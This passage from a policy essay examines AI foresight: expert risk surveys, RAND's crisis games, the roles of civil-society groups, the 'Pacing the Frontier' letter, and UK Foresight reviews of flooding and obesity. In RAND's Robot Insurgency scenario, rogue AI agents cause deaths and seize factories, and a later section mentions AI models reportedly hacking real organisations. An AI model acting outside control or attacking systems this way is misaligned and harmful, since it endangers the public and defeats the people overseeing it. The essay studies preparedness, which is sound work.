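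The percentages are also easy to misread. MIT describes the figures as probability distributions in one place and as the percentage of experts who chose a severity level in another. A 10 per cent figure could mean that the experts all see a one in ten chance of catastrophe, or that they disagree sharply, with one in ten expecting it and the others not. A brief that quotes the survey's headline finding about 18 of the 24 risks should explain which meaning applies.

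The comparison with mitigations comes closest to advice, because it shows where experts think action would reduce severity most. A ministry could use it to choose which risk to work on, but would still have to find the right measure elsewhere, since the ratings cover mitigations as a group.

### Inside one of RAND's games

RAND says on its *"Day After" AGI Games* page that it has run hundreds of simulations. Players don't have to prepare for the two-hour sessions, so RAND can repeat each one with different people. The Ottawa workshop on AI and national security lasted a full day, which allowed more depth but is harder for busy officials to attend.

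In the scenario Robot Insurgency, players take the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. A cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. After an expert briefs them and takes their questions, the players discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared and agree on advice to the president. In the second turn, a week later in the story, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now taking over factories. At the end, the players review their first decisions, and some groups also work backwards to identify what could have prevented the crisis.

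Note-takers record the issues the players struggle with, the capabilities they wish they had and the plans they would need. They also record needs that the discussion only implies, so the report may include some that no player asked for. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs. For the 26 economic games, they used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and checked the results themselves.

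RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times in 2025. It counted 33 analysts and 17 current or former officials among the 50 players. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. RAND invited many of the officials because they worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so probably few of them thought the subject was overblown.

Three later reports cover many more games, but their totals should not be added together.

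| Report | Games | Dates | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic and societal impacts | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society |
| Five scenarios | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society; Cyber Surprise; European Energy; Korean energy; Remote Control |
| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Games held in Europe or set there |

The Business and Civil Society scenario appears in both sets of 26 games, and the dates overlap. RAND's five-scenario report includes European Energy, which also fits the description of RAND's European set. The summaries do not give the number of shared games. The three reports would cover 69 games if none were shared, but only about 30 with the greatest possible overlap (the 26 economic games plus at least one from each of the other four scenarios). If two of these reports give the same advice, it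 may therefore come from the same players.

### From what players said to what RAND advises

RAND's Robot Insurgency recommends, among other things, that the government be able to trace an AI cyberattack quickly to whoever launched it. The recommendation came from the players' discussion of how to respond to different attackers. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to act before China could move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI was acting alone, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They could not prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time, so they asked for faster attribution, which RAND's analysts listed first among the key issues.

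The gap is real, but the scenario writers created the need by withholding the attacker's identity. Earlier exercises of this kind had the same problem. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, a report on some of them, says that their scenario "highlighted from the start" that such a war has no front line. A reader could have learned that from the scenario without anyone playing it.

The game also doesn't show how much it would help to attribute attacks faster. The players listed measures worth taking whoever the attacker was, such as isolating compromised data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. If those measures would prevent most of the damage, they might be a better use of the money than faster attribution, and the notes from the game could support either recommendation.

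A second recommendation comes from the economic games, where players warned that jobs would disappear faster than retraining and unemployment systems could respond. RAND advises governments to monitor the labour market in real time and to authorise emergency spending in advance, so that it starts when displacement passes a threshold. This is a sensible response to the players' concern about speed, though it has the usual difficulties of automatic triggers. The games did not model how the labour market would respond to players' decisions, so they did not test whether the payments would start in time or reach the right people.

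A tabletop exercise with events fixed in advance can show, through the players' opinions, which gaps experienced people notice, but not whether a remedy would work. In Robot Insurgency, the second turn happens regardless of what the players decided in the first, so a group that made excellent decisions would still find AI agents taking over factories a week later.

All four groups wanted to be able to shut down infected machines, and RAND lists a targeted shutdown among the capabilities to develop, but this remedy may add to the danger. If every robot and vehicle had a remote switch, an intruder who gained control of the switches could stop them all. Players in two of the groups raised security and civil rights concerns themselves, and some suggested building the switches physically into the machines. The groups' agreement is also weaker evidence for the remedy than it seems, because the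 scenario already described the government as considering a shutdown.

RAND doesn't claim to have tested the remedies. It planned to run the scenario again with some of them in place, for example by letting players trace the attack immediately. That would be more informative, particularly if RAND chose at random which groups received the new capability and asked outside experts to judge each group's decisions without knowing which groups had it. The experts could still judge only the decisions, because the game can't determine their consequences.

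RAND can also check players' views against other evidence. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines five exercises with a review of published research and interviews with people in business and civil society. The interviewees could object to a proposal that had sounded good in a two-hour game.

### The case for rehearsal

Defenders of exercises can reply that producing recommendations is only part of their purpose. Girven, who co-wrote several of the RAND reports, compares the games to feedback in a control system and calls preparedness a discipline that people have to practise. Officials who have worked through a simulated crisis together know whom to call in a real one. They may also discover during the exercise that they lack a power everyone assumed they had.

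The point about missing powers is the stronger part of this reply because people can check it after the game. The Robot Insurgency players doubted that the government could order a selective shutdown. They also noted that it would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about the AI's behaviour. Lawyers can check the first point by reading the statutes, and officials can check the second by asking the companies. If the power is missing, that finding is no longer a matter of opinion, although a legislature must still decide whether to grant the power. Pandemic exercises before 2020 showed that a gap can remain after an exercise has found it.

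There is less evidence about the contacts participants make. RAND's report on Robot Insurgency covers what players said during the game, but not what they did afterwards. The nearest evidence comes from 33 American workshops on adapting to climate change, held between 2017 and 2020. Participants commonly said that they had learned something and deepened relationships with others who attended, and they named projects that followed. These are self-reports, and people rarely say that a day they gave up was wasted. In later workshops of the same kind, results were better where there was a local champion and continued support from the organisers, both of which someone would have to arrange for a two-hour game among strangers.

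RAND's best-known claim to have influenced a decision comes from a game it ran in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. RAND simulated a Russian invasion of the Baltic states with maps, pieces and dice, and found that they could fall within 36 hours. Regnier notes that the study is said to have shaped NATO's decision to make one of its largest deployments of troops in Europe. Crimea had already given NATO a strong reason to send troops, so nobody can say how much the game added. Its advantage over Robot Insurgency was that its rules determined the result of each move, so sceptical officers could dispute a rule or play again with more troops on the board. Nobody yet knows enough about AI crises to write rules that both sides would accept.

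RAND could find out cheaply whether its games create useful contacts. It could invite twice as many officials as it has places for, choose the players at random, and ask everyone six months later whom they had consulted about AI and whether they had checked their agency's legal powers. The answers from officials who weren't chosen would show how much of this happens without a game.

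## What civil-society groups can do with the analysis

After its economic games, RAND advised governments to authorise emergency payments before a wave of layoffs begins. A union has no public money to spend, so it cannot follow this advice itself, though it could urge ministers to do so. It can often do more with the risk pathway behind the advice, which may include steps the union can influence directly.

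Civil-society groups act mainly by publicising dangers, monitoring companies and public bodies, going to court, bargaining with employers, answering official consultations and supporting people who come to harm. A ministry is limited mainly by its legal powers and budget, whereas a union needs members who will act together and a legal charity needs a client whose case a court will hear. A ministry can also make a rule before anyone is harmed, while courts and complaints services deal mostly with people who already have been.

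### One pathway, four recommendations

Suppose a benefits office buys an AI system to flag possibly fraudulent claims for caseworkers to check. A manager who has to cut costs misuses it by stopping payments as soon as it flags a claim. The caseworkers are too busy to check the flags, and nobody outside the office knows how often the system is wrong. Claimants get no explanation that they could challenge, and some fall behind on their rent and lose their homes.

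Some invented figures illustrate how many honest people this could affect. The office handles 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The system flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims (800) and 2 per cent of the 99,000 honest ones (1,980). Of the 2,780 flagged claims, 71 per cent are honest, even though the supplier could truthfully advertise that 98 per cent of honest claims go unflagged. At half an hour each, checking all the flagged claims would take 1,390 hours, or most of a year's work for one caseworker.

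| Who acts | Recommendation | Means | Step in the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Forbid offices to stop a payment until a caseworker has checked the claim, and fund the checks | Regulation and budget | A manager treats a flag as proof |
| Union for the office's staff | Secure half an hour for each check and protection for staff who overrule the system | Bargaining | Caseworkers are too busy to check |
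| Consumer body | Publish every quarter how many stopped payments the office later restored | Complaints and requests for official data | Nobody outside knows the error rate |
| Legal charity | Bring a case for a claimant who lost payments without an explanation | Litigation | Claimants cannot challenge the decision |

The ministry's rule would probably prevent the most harm, and one extra caseworker costs little. But the ministry may have demanded the savings itself, and the other three can act without its agreement. They can also help one another, since the union's members know which checks the office skips and the consumer body may hear from someone the charity could represent. The complaints will understate the problem if people who have lost their homes are the least likely to complain. The groups' interests can also conflict, because the union has a reason to want more human checks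 even when they are slow, while claimants want quick decisions.

Several civil-society groups, joined by the trade-union federation FNV, won a court case against SyRI, a Dutch government system that combined data from different agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The law had by then been in force for about six years, so litigation can be as slow as legislation. Litigation is even harder to use against a danger such as loss of control over AI, because nobody could claim damages until the harm had happened. A legal charity worried about that would need to challenge an earlier step, such as a developer's failure to publish a safety test that the law required.

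### The Mont Fleur scenarios

All four recommendations rely on a pathway that someone else has already described. But in South Africa in 1991 and 1992, people from unions, campaigns, political parties and companies worked out the possible futures themselves.

South Africa's government released Nelson Mandela in February 1990 and legalised the African National Congress (ANC) and other opposition organisations. The first elections open to all races followed in April 1994. In between, people set up dozens of forums on subjects such as housing and education. In mid-1991 Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, was asked to organise another conference on the economy. He decided to try scenarios instead and, with the political scientist Vincent Maphai, assembled a team of 22. Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992) contains the team's text and a later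 introduction by Adam Kahane, the scenario planner from Shell who ran the meetings.

The team included Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni from the ANC's economics department, an economist from the rival Pan Africanist Congress (PAC), a trade-union official, a senior manager from the Chamber of Mines, the chairman of a retail group and a leader of the Black Sash, a women's anti-apartheid organisation. Kahane says they came from across the ideological spectrum, but the 1992 text describes them as a left-of-centre group. None of them is listed as holding office in the governing National Party. Kahane regrets that the Inkatha Freedom Party, a mainly Zulu party in violent conflict with the ANC, was also missing. Members took part as individuals, without committing their organisations to anything. A German political foundation and a Swiss development agency paid for the project, and the head of the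 foundation's South African office also took part.

The team met for three days at a time in September and November 1991 and March 1992, at the Mont Fleur conference centre outside Cape Town. They began with 30 stories and dropped any that were implausible or inconsistent, such as one in which the Chinese Red Army helped to liberate the country. That left nine, which they reduced to four. The four differ in whether negotiations produce a settlement, whether the transition is quick and decisive, and whether the new government's policies are sustainable.

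| Scenario | Answers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | No settlement | The government forms an alliance with moderates, resistance and repression grow, and the parties probably return to talks in worse conditions |
| Lame Duck | Settlement, slow transition | A coalition restricted by vetoes satisfies nobody, and investors hold back |
| Icarus | Settlement, quick transition, unsustainable policies | Heavy spending brings a boom for a year or two, then a collapse that leaves the poor worse off |
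| Flight of the Flamingos | Settlement, quick transition, sustainable policies | Growth starts slowly and averages almost 5 per cent a year, and poorer people's incomes rise fastest |

The team drafted Ostrich ten days after white voters had backed negotiations in a referendum, when most observers expected an interim government within months. By the time the scenarios came out, events since May looked much like Ostrich. The members never agreed on where Flamingos would lead, since some hoped for socialism and others for freer markets, but they did agree that armed revolution, continued minority rule and a spending spree would all fail.

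The team then tried to reach people who would never attend a workshop. A national newspaper, *The Weekly Mail & The Guardian Weekly*, carried the scenarios as a 14-page insert, and the team made a 30-minute video that mixed cartoons with talks by its members. The University of the Western Cape's *Future options for SA to go public* (1992) announced a press launch for 27 August. Members also presented the scenarios to more than fifty groups, including companies, unions and the leaders of the ANC and PAC.

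The scenario names caught on. Kahane mentions a Sunday sermon about Flamingos and a caller to a rural radio programme who was worried about a Lame Duck. F. W. de Klerk, the president, reportedly said, "I am not an Ostrich." A union or charity that wants its members to discuss an AI pathway could name it in a similar way, since few members will read a technical report but many could argue about a named future.

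### What Mont Fleur can take credit for

Some claims made for the project are very large. The Mail & Guardian, successor to the newspaper that carried the insert, has called the use of such scenarios one of the keys to the country's transition. A history commissioned by the United Nations Development Programme allowed that the project could be called "a spectacular success", but the history's researchers relied mainly on interviews with participants, as Galer (2004) explains in *Scenarios of change in South Africa*.

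Kahane's claims are more modest, although he is judging his own work. He writes that the project did not resolve the crisis and that its ideas were not new. He credits it with giving people a shared vocabulary and creating contacts between influential people who disagreed. He also says at least one party, which he doesn't name, reconsidered its approach to the constitutional negotiations.

The claim about economic policy is harder to judge. Icarus was a warning to the left from a team that included some of the left's best-known economists. The government elected in 1994 was unexpectedly cautious with money, and Manuel later became finance minister and Mboweni governor of the central bank. But ANC leaders had been moving toward such caution for years. The historian Bill Freund notes that they met the chairman of Anglo American, the mining company, in Zambia in the mid-1980s, and that Mboweni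 attended a meeting with finance ministry representatives in Switzerland in 1989.

Other scenario teams addressed the same people. Anglo American presented its "High Road" and "Low Road" scenarios to between 25,000 and 30,000 South Africans. A team from the financial companies Nedcor and Old Mutual reached more than 45,000 people, including de Klerk and members of the ANC's executive, between January 1991 and June 1992. Galer planned interviews to find out how much this work had contributed, and left the question open. Mont Fleur can reasonably be credited with the vocabulary and the contacts, but nobody can say how much it changed policy.

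The Mont Fleur scenario exercise also did not guarantee unions a say later on. In 1996 the ANC government adopted a strict economic programme known as GEAR. Rob Davies, a member of the Mont Fleur team who later became a minister, complained that the government had drawn it up without first consulting Cosatu, the main union federation, or the Communist Party, according to The Conversation's *Former minister's memoir is a candid critique of South Africa's political economy*. Manuel, who had worked on the scenarios with Davies, defended the consultation, though a contributor to the South African blog site Thought Leader was not persuaded.

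### Receiving an analysis or helping to choose its questions

Civil-society groups that help choose the questions can change what an analysis covers, while those that receive a finished analysis can use, dispute or ignore it. For example, a union would probably have objected if it had taken part when the Centre for Future Generations dropped job loss from the factors behind its AI scenarios. The Mont Fleur team wrote its own list of stories, while players in RAND's game for business and civil society respond to a crisis that RAND wrote.

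The case for participation starts with the value judgements involved in choosing questions. Expertise in AI does not entitle an analyst to decide for everyone whether job loss matters more than cyberattacks. If the people affected help to decide, they have more reason to accept the analysis as fair, even when they dislike its conclusions. They may also know things that the analysts don't, as the caseworkers do in the invented benefits office.

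According to ANZSOG's *Using strategic foresight as evidence in policymaking* (2026), Laura De Vito and Gaia Taffoni set three conditions for treating foresight as legitimate evidence. The methods must be robust, the project must suit local needs, and the process must be inclusive. For them, inclusivity means that organisers should consider both whom they invite and whether the way they frame an issue favours certain groups.

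This is a better argument for fairness than for accuracy, since a team can include everyone and still be wrong. Patrick Bond, a critic of the South African exercises, wrote in 1993 that their "carefully handpicked participants" cared more about reaching a deal than about good analysis. Galer replies that the conversation can help people with opposed views develop a common language, whatever the quality of the analysis. That may be enough for parties trying to avoid a civil war, but a union that wants to know which jobs AI threatens also needs accurate analysis.

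Participation also takes a lot of time. Three workshops of three days for 22 people come to almost 200 working days, before counting the work in between. A ministry can spare someone for nine days more easily than a charity with five staff can. Organisers could pay small groups for their time, or involve them only in choosing the questions and reviewing the draft, which would take much less time than full membership of the team.

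Powerful participants or funders may also capture the process. The economist Sampie Terreblanche argued that South Africa's scenario exercises were part of an effort by big business to keep its privileges under democracy, and that this was why they emphasised the dangers of populist spending. Galer thinks there is some truth in this. A warning against spending was more persuasive from left-wing economists than from a mining company, so a company that wanted to spread it would have had good reason to involve them. AI companies have similar reasons to invite charities and also control much of the information. Organisers can reduce the risk by publishing who paid, who chose the questions and where participants disagreed.

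Taking part in a government's foresight process can reduce a group's independence, even if the process is honest. A union that helped to write the scenarios will find it awkward to attack a policy based on them, and its members may suspect that their leaders have changed sides. Taking part as individuals, as the Mont Fleur members did, only partly solves this because the public still associates well-known people with their organisations. A legal charity that may have to sue a ministry could sensibly stay out of the process and use the published analysis, while other groups take part.

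Non-profits that specialise in AI produced much of the foresight published in 2025 and 2026, including *AI 2027* and the Future of Life Institute's project with the Federation of American Scientists. Groups with wider concerns have often had a smaller role, such as commenting on drafts of the International AI Safety Report. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), a student research project, examined what such groups could do through informal diplomacy, with Latin America as the main case. The experts surveyed considered civil-society groups and academic researchers the most trustworthy actors and companies the least, but thought that civil-society groups and researchers lacked the power to shape results.

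Ebner and colleagues recommend giving civil-society groups more say in setting standards and evaluating how governments manage AI. They also think countries could soon agree to share reports of AI incidents, because this would not require access to companies' secrets. A consumer body that already collects complaints about AI could contribute them. However, the survey recorded experts' opinions, so it does not show that giving civil-society groups more power improves decisions.

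### *Pacing the Frontier*: a pathway reduced to one demand

A group that wants publicity usually has to leave out most of a pathway. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

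The signatories argued in two short paragraphs that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. Society may then need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

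This narrow request attracted people with very different views. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberately controlling the pace of AI development would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wants the option of an indefinite ban. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes this breadth of support to the letter's wording, which separated preparing to act from acting, avoided words such as "pause" and did not describe the worst dangers explicitly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported it.

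A launch-day copy of the list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) under the title *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, including 267 anonymous ones and 533 from Anthropic employees. The signatories are probably a small share of the workforce, however. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn figures, that about 4 per cent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed. This does not show that the others opposed the letter, since many may never have seen it.

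Congressman Gottheimer endorsed the letter a week later in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), but he also cited recent incidents in which AI models had hacked real organisations. OpenAI had disclosed one of these incidents a week before the letter came out, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that it had alarmed even the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The letter may have given worried politicians something to support, but they also had other reasons to worry.

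To reach agreement, the signatories avoided naming an agency, date, budget or particular tool, so a US official could endorse the request without doing anything. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity, which call for very different tools. The single demand also left out steps that need no international agreement. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed, wanted to start with stronger rules on what American developers disclose about training and using their models. The demand gave a union worried about layoffs nothing to bargain over.

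Some news coverage misreported even this short request. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) correctly explained that the tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. But the headline of Gold (2026), *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, left out the condition. *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data*, an Information Age article from an Australian professional body, said that the signatories had "begged" the US government to slow AI down. The organisers could have made this mistake less likely by adding a sentence to the letter saying that they were not calling for a slowdown now.

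Another staff letter shows the advantage of asking for something the recipient can do alone. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on its use of AI. The companies could agree or refuse, and the staff could later check what the contracts allowed. The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories have no comparable way to tell whether the US government has done what they asked.

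The organisers of a future letter could keep the short demand and add a list of specific measures that signatories could endorse one by one, such as disclosure rules or ways to monitor AI chips. People who agreed only with the general demand could still sign, and officials would see how many signatories supported each measure.

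## What past foresight exercises changed

It is too early to know whether the letter *Pacing the Frontier* changed anything. Evaluators have had much longer to follow older foresight exercises, including British studies of flooding and obesity and three epidemic rehearsals. They can usually establish what governments did afterwards, but find it harder to show that the exercise was the cause.

Uptake, the use an audience makes of an analysis, has four levels. At the first, officials know about a report. At the second, they cite it. At the third, it changes a decision they make, and at the fourth, that decision has a practical result, such as fewer flooded homes. A report can reach one level without reaching the next, since ministers sometimes cite a report to defend a decision they have already made. Officials can also act on a report without citing it.

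Penning-Rowsell, Evans and colleagues (2013), in *From flood science to flood policy*, assessed a British flood project seven years after it ended. Their benchmark was "influencing", one step on a "staircase" of impacts devised by Ron Johnston. They looked for awareness and for influence on policy, because new flood defences can take decades to plan and build. Evaluators who wait for the defences find it harder to work out how much of a change a report caused, because other causes accumulate over the years and the people involved forget what persuaded them.

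### Eight British projects compared

*The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008) compared eight projects that the UK government's Foresight unit had run since 2002. The London School of Economics team carried out 50 interviews and an online survey. They also counted mentions of each project in the press and on government, university and other websites, which let them check participants' claims.

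| Project | Overall impact | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Future Flooding | Major in most sectors | Fed a national strategy and a rise in funding |
| Tackling Obesities | Major in most sectors | Fed a national strategy within three months |
| Infectious Diseases | Major in some sectors | Plant and animal health agencies jointly developed a handheld diagnostic device |
| Brain Science and Addiction | Major in some sectors | Many citations in government, few specific effects |
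| Cognitive Systems | Moderate | Helped to shape later research programmes |
| Cyber Trust | Moderate | Helped to shape later research programmes |
| Intelligent Infrastructure | Moderate | A claimed use in transport planning that nobody could confirm |
| Electromagnetic Spectrum | Low or uncertain | Possibly some use by the Ministry of Defence |

Government websites often cited Brain Science and Addiction, but the reviewers struggled to find anyone who could name a large effect, and one interviewee recalled that the project "went flat" after a fanfare. A researcher said that the Department for Transport had incorporated scenarios from Intelligent Infrastructure into its business planning, but the reviewers could not find anyone at the department to confirm this.

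Counting search results can rank foresight projects differently depending on where the evaluator searches. When Penning-Rowsell and colleagues later repeated the count, a Google search for the infectious-diseases project gave 33,800 results, almost three times as many as for the flood project. In academic databases, however, the flood project had 81 citations and the infectious-diseases project had five.

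The two methods also gave different results for charities. Survey respondents rated the projects' impact on the voluntary sector 3.3 out of 7, the joint lowest score, but 57 per cent said they were unsure. Most respondents were scientists, who may have had little to do with charities. The web searches showed that charities and campaign groups were among the most frequent users of the reports, and the interviews supported this. The British Heart Foundation and Cancer Research UK said the projects had raised awareness of their work. The National Flood Forum used the flood project as a basis for working with insurers on incentives for householders to protect their homes. One campaigner described the reports as "hooks" for messages the organisation already wanted to promote, which shows that the organisation used the analysis but not that the analysis changed anyone's mind.

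Dunleavy and colleagues also contrasted weak and strong project designs. In the weak design, the team starts with a broad subject and commissions reviews of the science before settling its questions. The reviews have too little in common to combine, and the core team writes a general report more or less independently of the evidence. In the strong design, the team first agrees on a few precise questions and asks every reviewer to answer them. It can then publish one full report that readers can follow from question to evidence to finding.

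The reviewers recommended that each project publish a two-page digest and a main report of 30 to 40 pages, and that the Foresight unit spend 30 to 40 per cent of a project's budget on follow-up after publication. They could not find out how much the unit was already spending on follow-up. The unit commissioned the review, and many of the interviewees had worked on the projects, so the review's praise deserves some caution. The unfavourable findings are more persuasive, since neither the unit nor the interviewees had much reason to volunteer them.

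### Future Flooding

Future Flooding, a study for the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) from 2002 to 2004, examined how the risk of flooding and coastal erosion in the UK might change over the following 100 years, and how government and business could best respond.

They divided flooding into sources, pathways and receptors. A source is weather, such as a storm surge or heavy rain. A pathway is the route the water takes, such as over a river bank and along a street. Receptors are whatever the water can harm, including people, buildings and wildlife. A pathway here is only the middle of the chain, whereas a risk pathway for AI runs from hazard to harm. This division helps planners find different kinds of measure. A government can weaken the sources by cutting greenhouse-gas emissions, block pathways with walls, and protect receptors by refusing permission to build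 on flood plains.

For each of four scenarios, about 45 senior scientists judged what would drive future flood risk, and a computer model estimated the damage across the country. Each scenario combined a level of climate change with a different course for British society and its economy. If flood policy stayed the same, risk would be between 1.5 and 20 times higher by the 2080s, depending on the scenario. In the worst case, a mix of engineering and other measures could reduce the damage from rivers and the sea from about £20 billion a year to about £2 billion. Holding risk at its existing level would require an average investment of £1 billion to £2 billion a year over the next 50 years. Some users later complained that each scenario changed the climate and society together, so they could not tell how much each contributed to the increase.

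In March 2005 the government published a flood strategy, *Making Space for Water*, which adopted the project's idea of combining hard measures such as walls with softer ones such as financial incentives. Officials told Dunleavy and colleagues that the strategy also adopted the project's estimate of the investment needed. But Defra and the Environment Agency had been modelling flood risk since 2001 and had supplied much of the project's material. One official judged the project "30 to 40 per cent significant" for the strategy.

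Such a figure describes how heavily somebody relied on a source, not how much of the result the source caused. Suppose a finance ministry will raise flood spending only if it has good evidence and there has been a recent flood. Spending would not rise without both, so each can be credited with the whole increase. Shares of credit can therefore add up to far more than 100 per cent.

The increase in funding is the strongest evidence that the project affected a decision. In 2007 the Treasury announced that annual spending on flood and coastal risk would rise from £600 million in 2007–08 to £800 million in 2010–11. The Government Office for Science's *Foresight Project* (2011), an official review of the project's impact, concludes that the Treasury "directly attributed" the increase to the project. But the Treasury, as quoted in the review, said only that the project had highlighted the likelihood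 of worse floods and that spending would rise "in line with this". The quotation also begins partway through a sentence and contains the word "both", so the Treasury had apparently credited a second study as well. Severe floods in England in the summer of 2007 gave ministers another reason to spend more.

Penning-Rowsell and colleagues concluded that the project "did not create policy change but facilitated its legitimation". Officials had already begun to move from building defences towards managing risk, and the project gave them authority and dramatic figures to support this shift. After seven years, the evaluators found little effect, if any, on actual flood schemes. Two of them, Penning-Rowsell and Evans, had been lead experts on the project, so they left the searches and a survey to Oxford researchers who had not worked on it. The survey received 15 replies to 23 letters, and the researchers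 chose whom to ask in consultation with the Government Office for Science.

Legitimising a change can still be valuable. Sir John Harman, who chaired the Environment Agency at the time, thought its internal reforms would have taken much longer to affect practice without the project, and that the government would probably have rejected some of them, such as moving coastal defences inland and letting the sea take some land. The effect on funding was less durable. One respondent noted in 2010 that recent cuts had departed from the project's spending recommendations.

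The project also had advantages that few others will have. The government's chief scientific adviser, Sir David King, made it a personal priority and persuaded other departments to take part. The team briefed interested groups throughout so that the results would surprise nobody. Most recipients liked the findings, because more flooding meant bigger budgets for engineers and researchers. The Treasury had less reason to be pleased, and the team was careful to present the costs as manageable. One academic told Dunleavy and colleagues that the team had deliberately presented the spending figures in a confusing way to avoid alarming the Treasury.

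Defra had told the team to leave policy to the department, and the evaluators believe that officials would have ignored a more argumentative report. A brief should normally name an actor, a date and a cost, but a foresight team can leave these out when a department is ready to supply them, as Defra was in its own strategy. Departments are rarely ready to do this for AI.

### Tackling Obesities

The Foresight unit published *Tackling Obesities: Future Choices* in October 2007. Its best-known product is a map of over 100 influences on body weight, including biology, psychology, food production and opportunities for exercise, with arrows showing how they affect each other, including through feedback. The project team also drew up four scenarios and asked experts how well 17 kinds of policy would work in each, an early example of stress-testing. They projected that without further action, 60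 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women could be obese by 2050, and concluded that individuals could not solve the problem alone.

The new National Obesity Observatory used the map to decide which evidence to collect, and Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, used it to show visitors how many things besides the media affect obesity. Food companies liked the project because it treated obesity as more than a question of what people eat. When Dunleavy and colleagues mentioned this to researchers, some replied that they would expect food companies to say that. A map with so many causes is more accurate than a short list, but it also lets each organisation point more easily to a cause that is somebody else's responsibility.

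In January 2008 the government published *Healthy Weight, Healthy Lives*, a £372 million strategy that aimed to return the proportion of overweight and obese children to its 2000 level by 2020. The Government Office for Science's *Tackling Obesities*, a review of the project's impact, found that the project had directly and significantly influenced the strategy. The review relied mainly on answers from people involved in the project, but other evidence supports its finding. Some of the project's lead researchers chaired or guided the panels that advised on the strategy, and the strategy appeared only three months after the project's report.

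Jebb (2017), one of the project's lead experts, looked back at it after ten years in *Dusting off Foresight's obesity report*. She noted that obesity had risen more slowly than the team had projected and that estimates for 2030 were almost ten percentage points lower, but she thought it would be "foolish" to credit the report. The timing supports her. According to the Nuffield Trust, adult obesity in England rose sharply between 1993 and 2001 and more slowly afterwards, so the slowdown began about six years before the report came out. The original projections may simply have been too high.

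The project shaped a major strategy to reduce obesity, but obesity has not fallen. The Health Survey for England's *Adults’ overweight and obesity* found that 30 per cent of adults were obese in 2024. The Obesity Health Alliance's *OHA comment latest National Child Measurement Programme data published* (2025) reported that, among children measured in the 2024/25 school year, 10.5 per cent of those aged four to five and 22.2 per cent of those aged ten to eleven were obese. The figure for the younger group was the highest since measurements began in 2006, apart from a peak during the pandemic.

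### Why so few obesity policies were ready to carry out

One explanation is how the government wrote its policies. *Is Obesity Policy in England Fit for Purpose?* (Theis and White, 2021) examined 689 policies from the 14 obesity strategies that governments published for England between 1992 and 2020. Theis and White checked whether each policy included seven kinds of information needed to carry it out and learn from it.

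| What the policy gave | All 689 policies | The 72 policies of the 2008 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone responsible | 71% | 21% |
| A target population | 57% | 57% |
| An explanation of how it would work | 56% | 61% |
| A time frame | 50% | 26% |
| A plan for monitoring or evaluation | 24% | 22% |
| Supporting evidence | 19% | 11% |
| A cost or budget | 9% | 18% |

Theis and White report that 59 policies (8 per cent by their rounding) met all seven criteria and that 197 (29 per cent) met none. Neither figure can be right, given their results for each strategy. For example, six policies in a 1999 strategy gave a cost, but no policy in that strategy cited any evidence, so none of the six can have met every criterion. The same check across all 14 strategies shows that at most 35 policies (5 per cent) met all seven and at most 112 (16 per cent) met none. The published totals are probably a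 calculation error, since 59 is also the number of policies that gave a cost and 197 is the number that named nobody responsible.

The 2008 strategy is the most interesting of the 14 because it drew on the most foresight. Only 15 of its 72 policies named someone responsible, compared with 117 of 118 in a 2005 plan for physical activity. Good analysis of a problem evidently does not ensure that officials will write usable policies. Some of the missing details may have appeared in later departmental plans, which Theis and White did not examine, but anyone trying to hold the government to its strategy would have had to look for them.

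The foresight team's main conclusion, that society would have to change as well as individuals, also influenced the 2008 strategy's reasoning more than its measures. Theis and White identified 33 policies in the strategy that could directly affect people's behaviour. Only two were "structural", meaning they would change what people are exposed to without relying on their knowledge or willpower, as a ban on advertising unhealthy food does. Another 19 partly changed people's surroundings, for example by providing healthier food in a canteen, and the remaining 12 depended mostly on individual effort.

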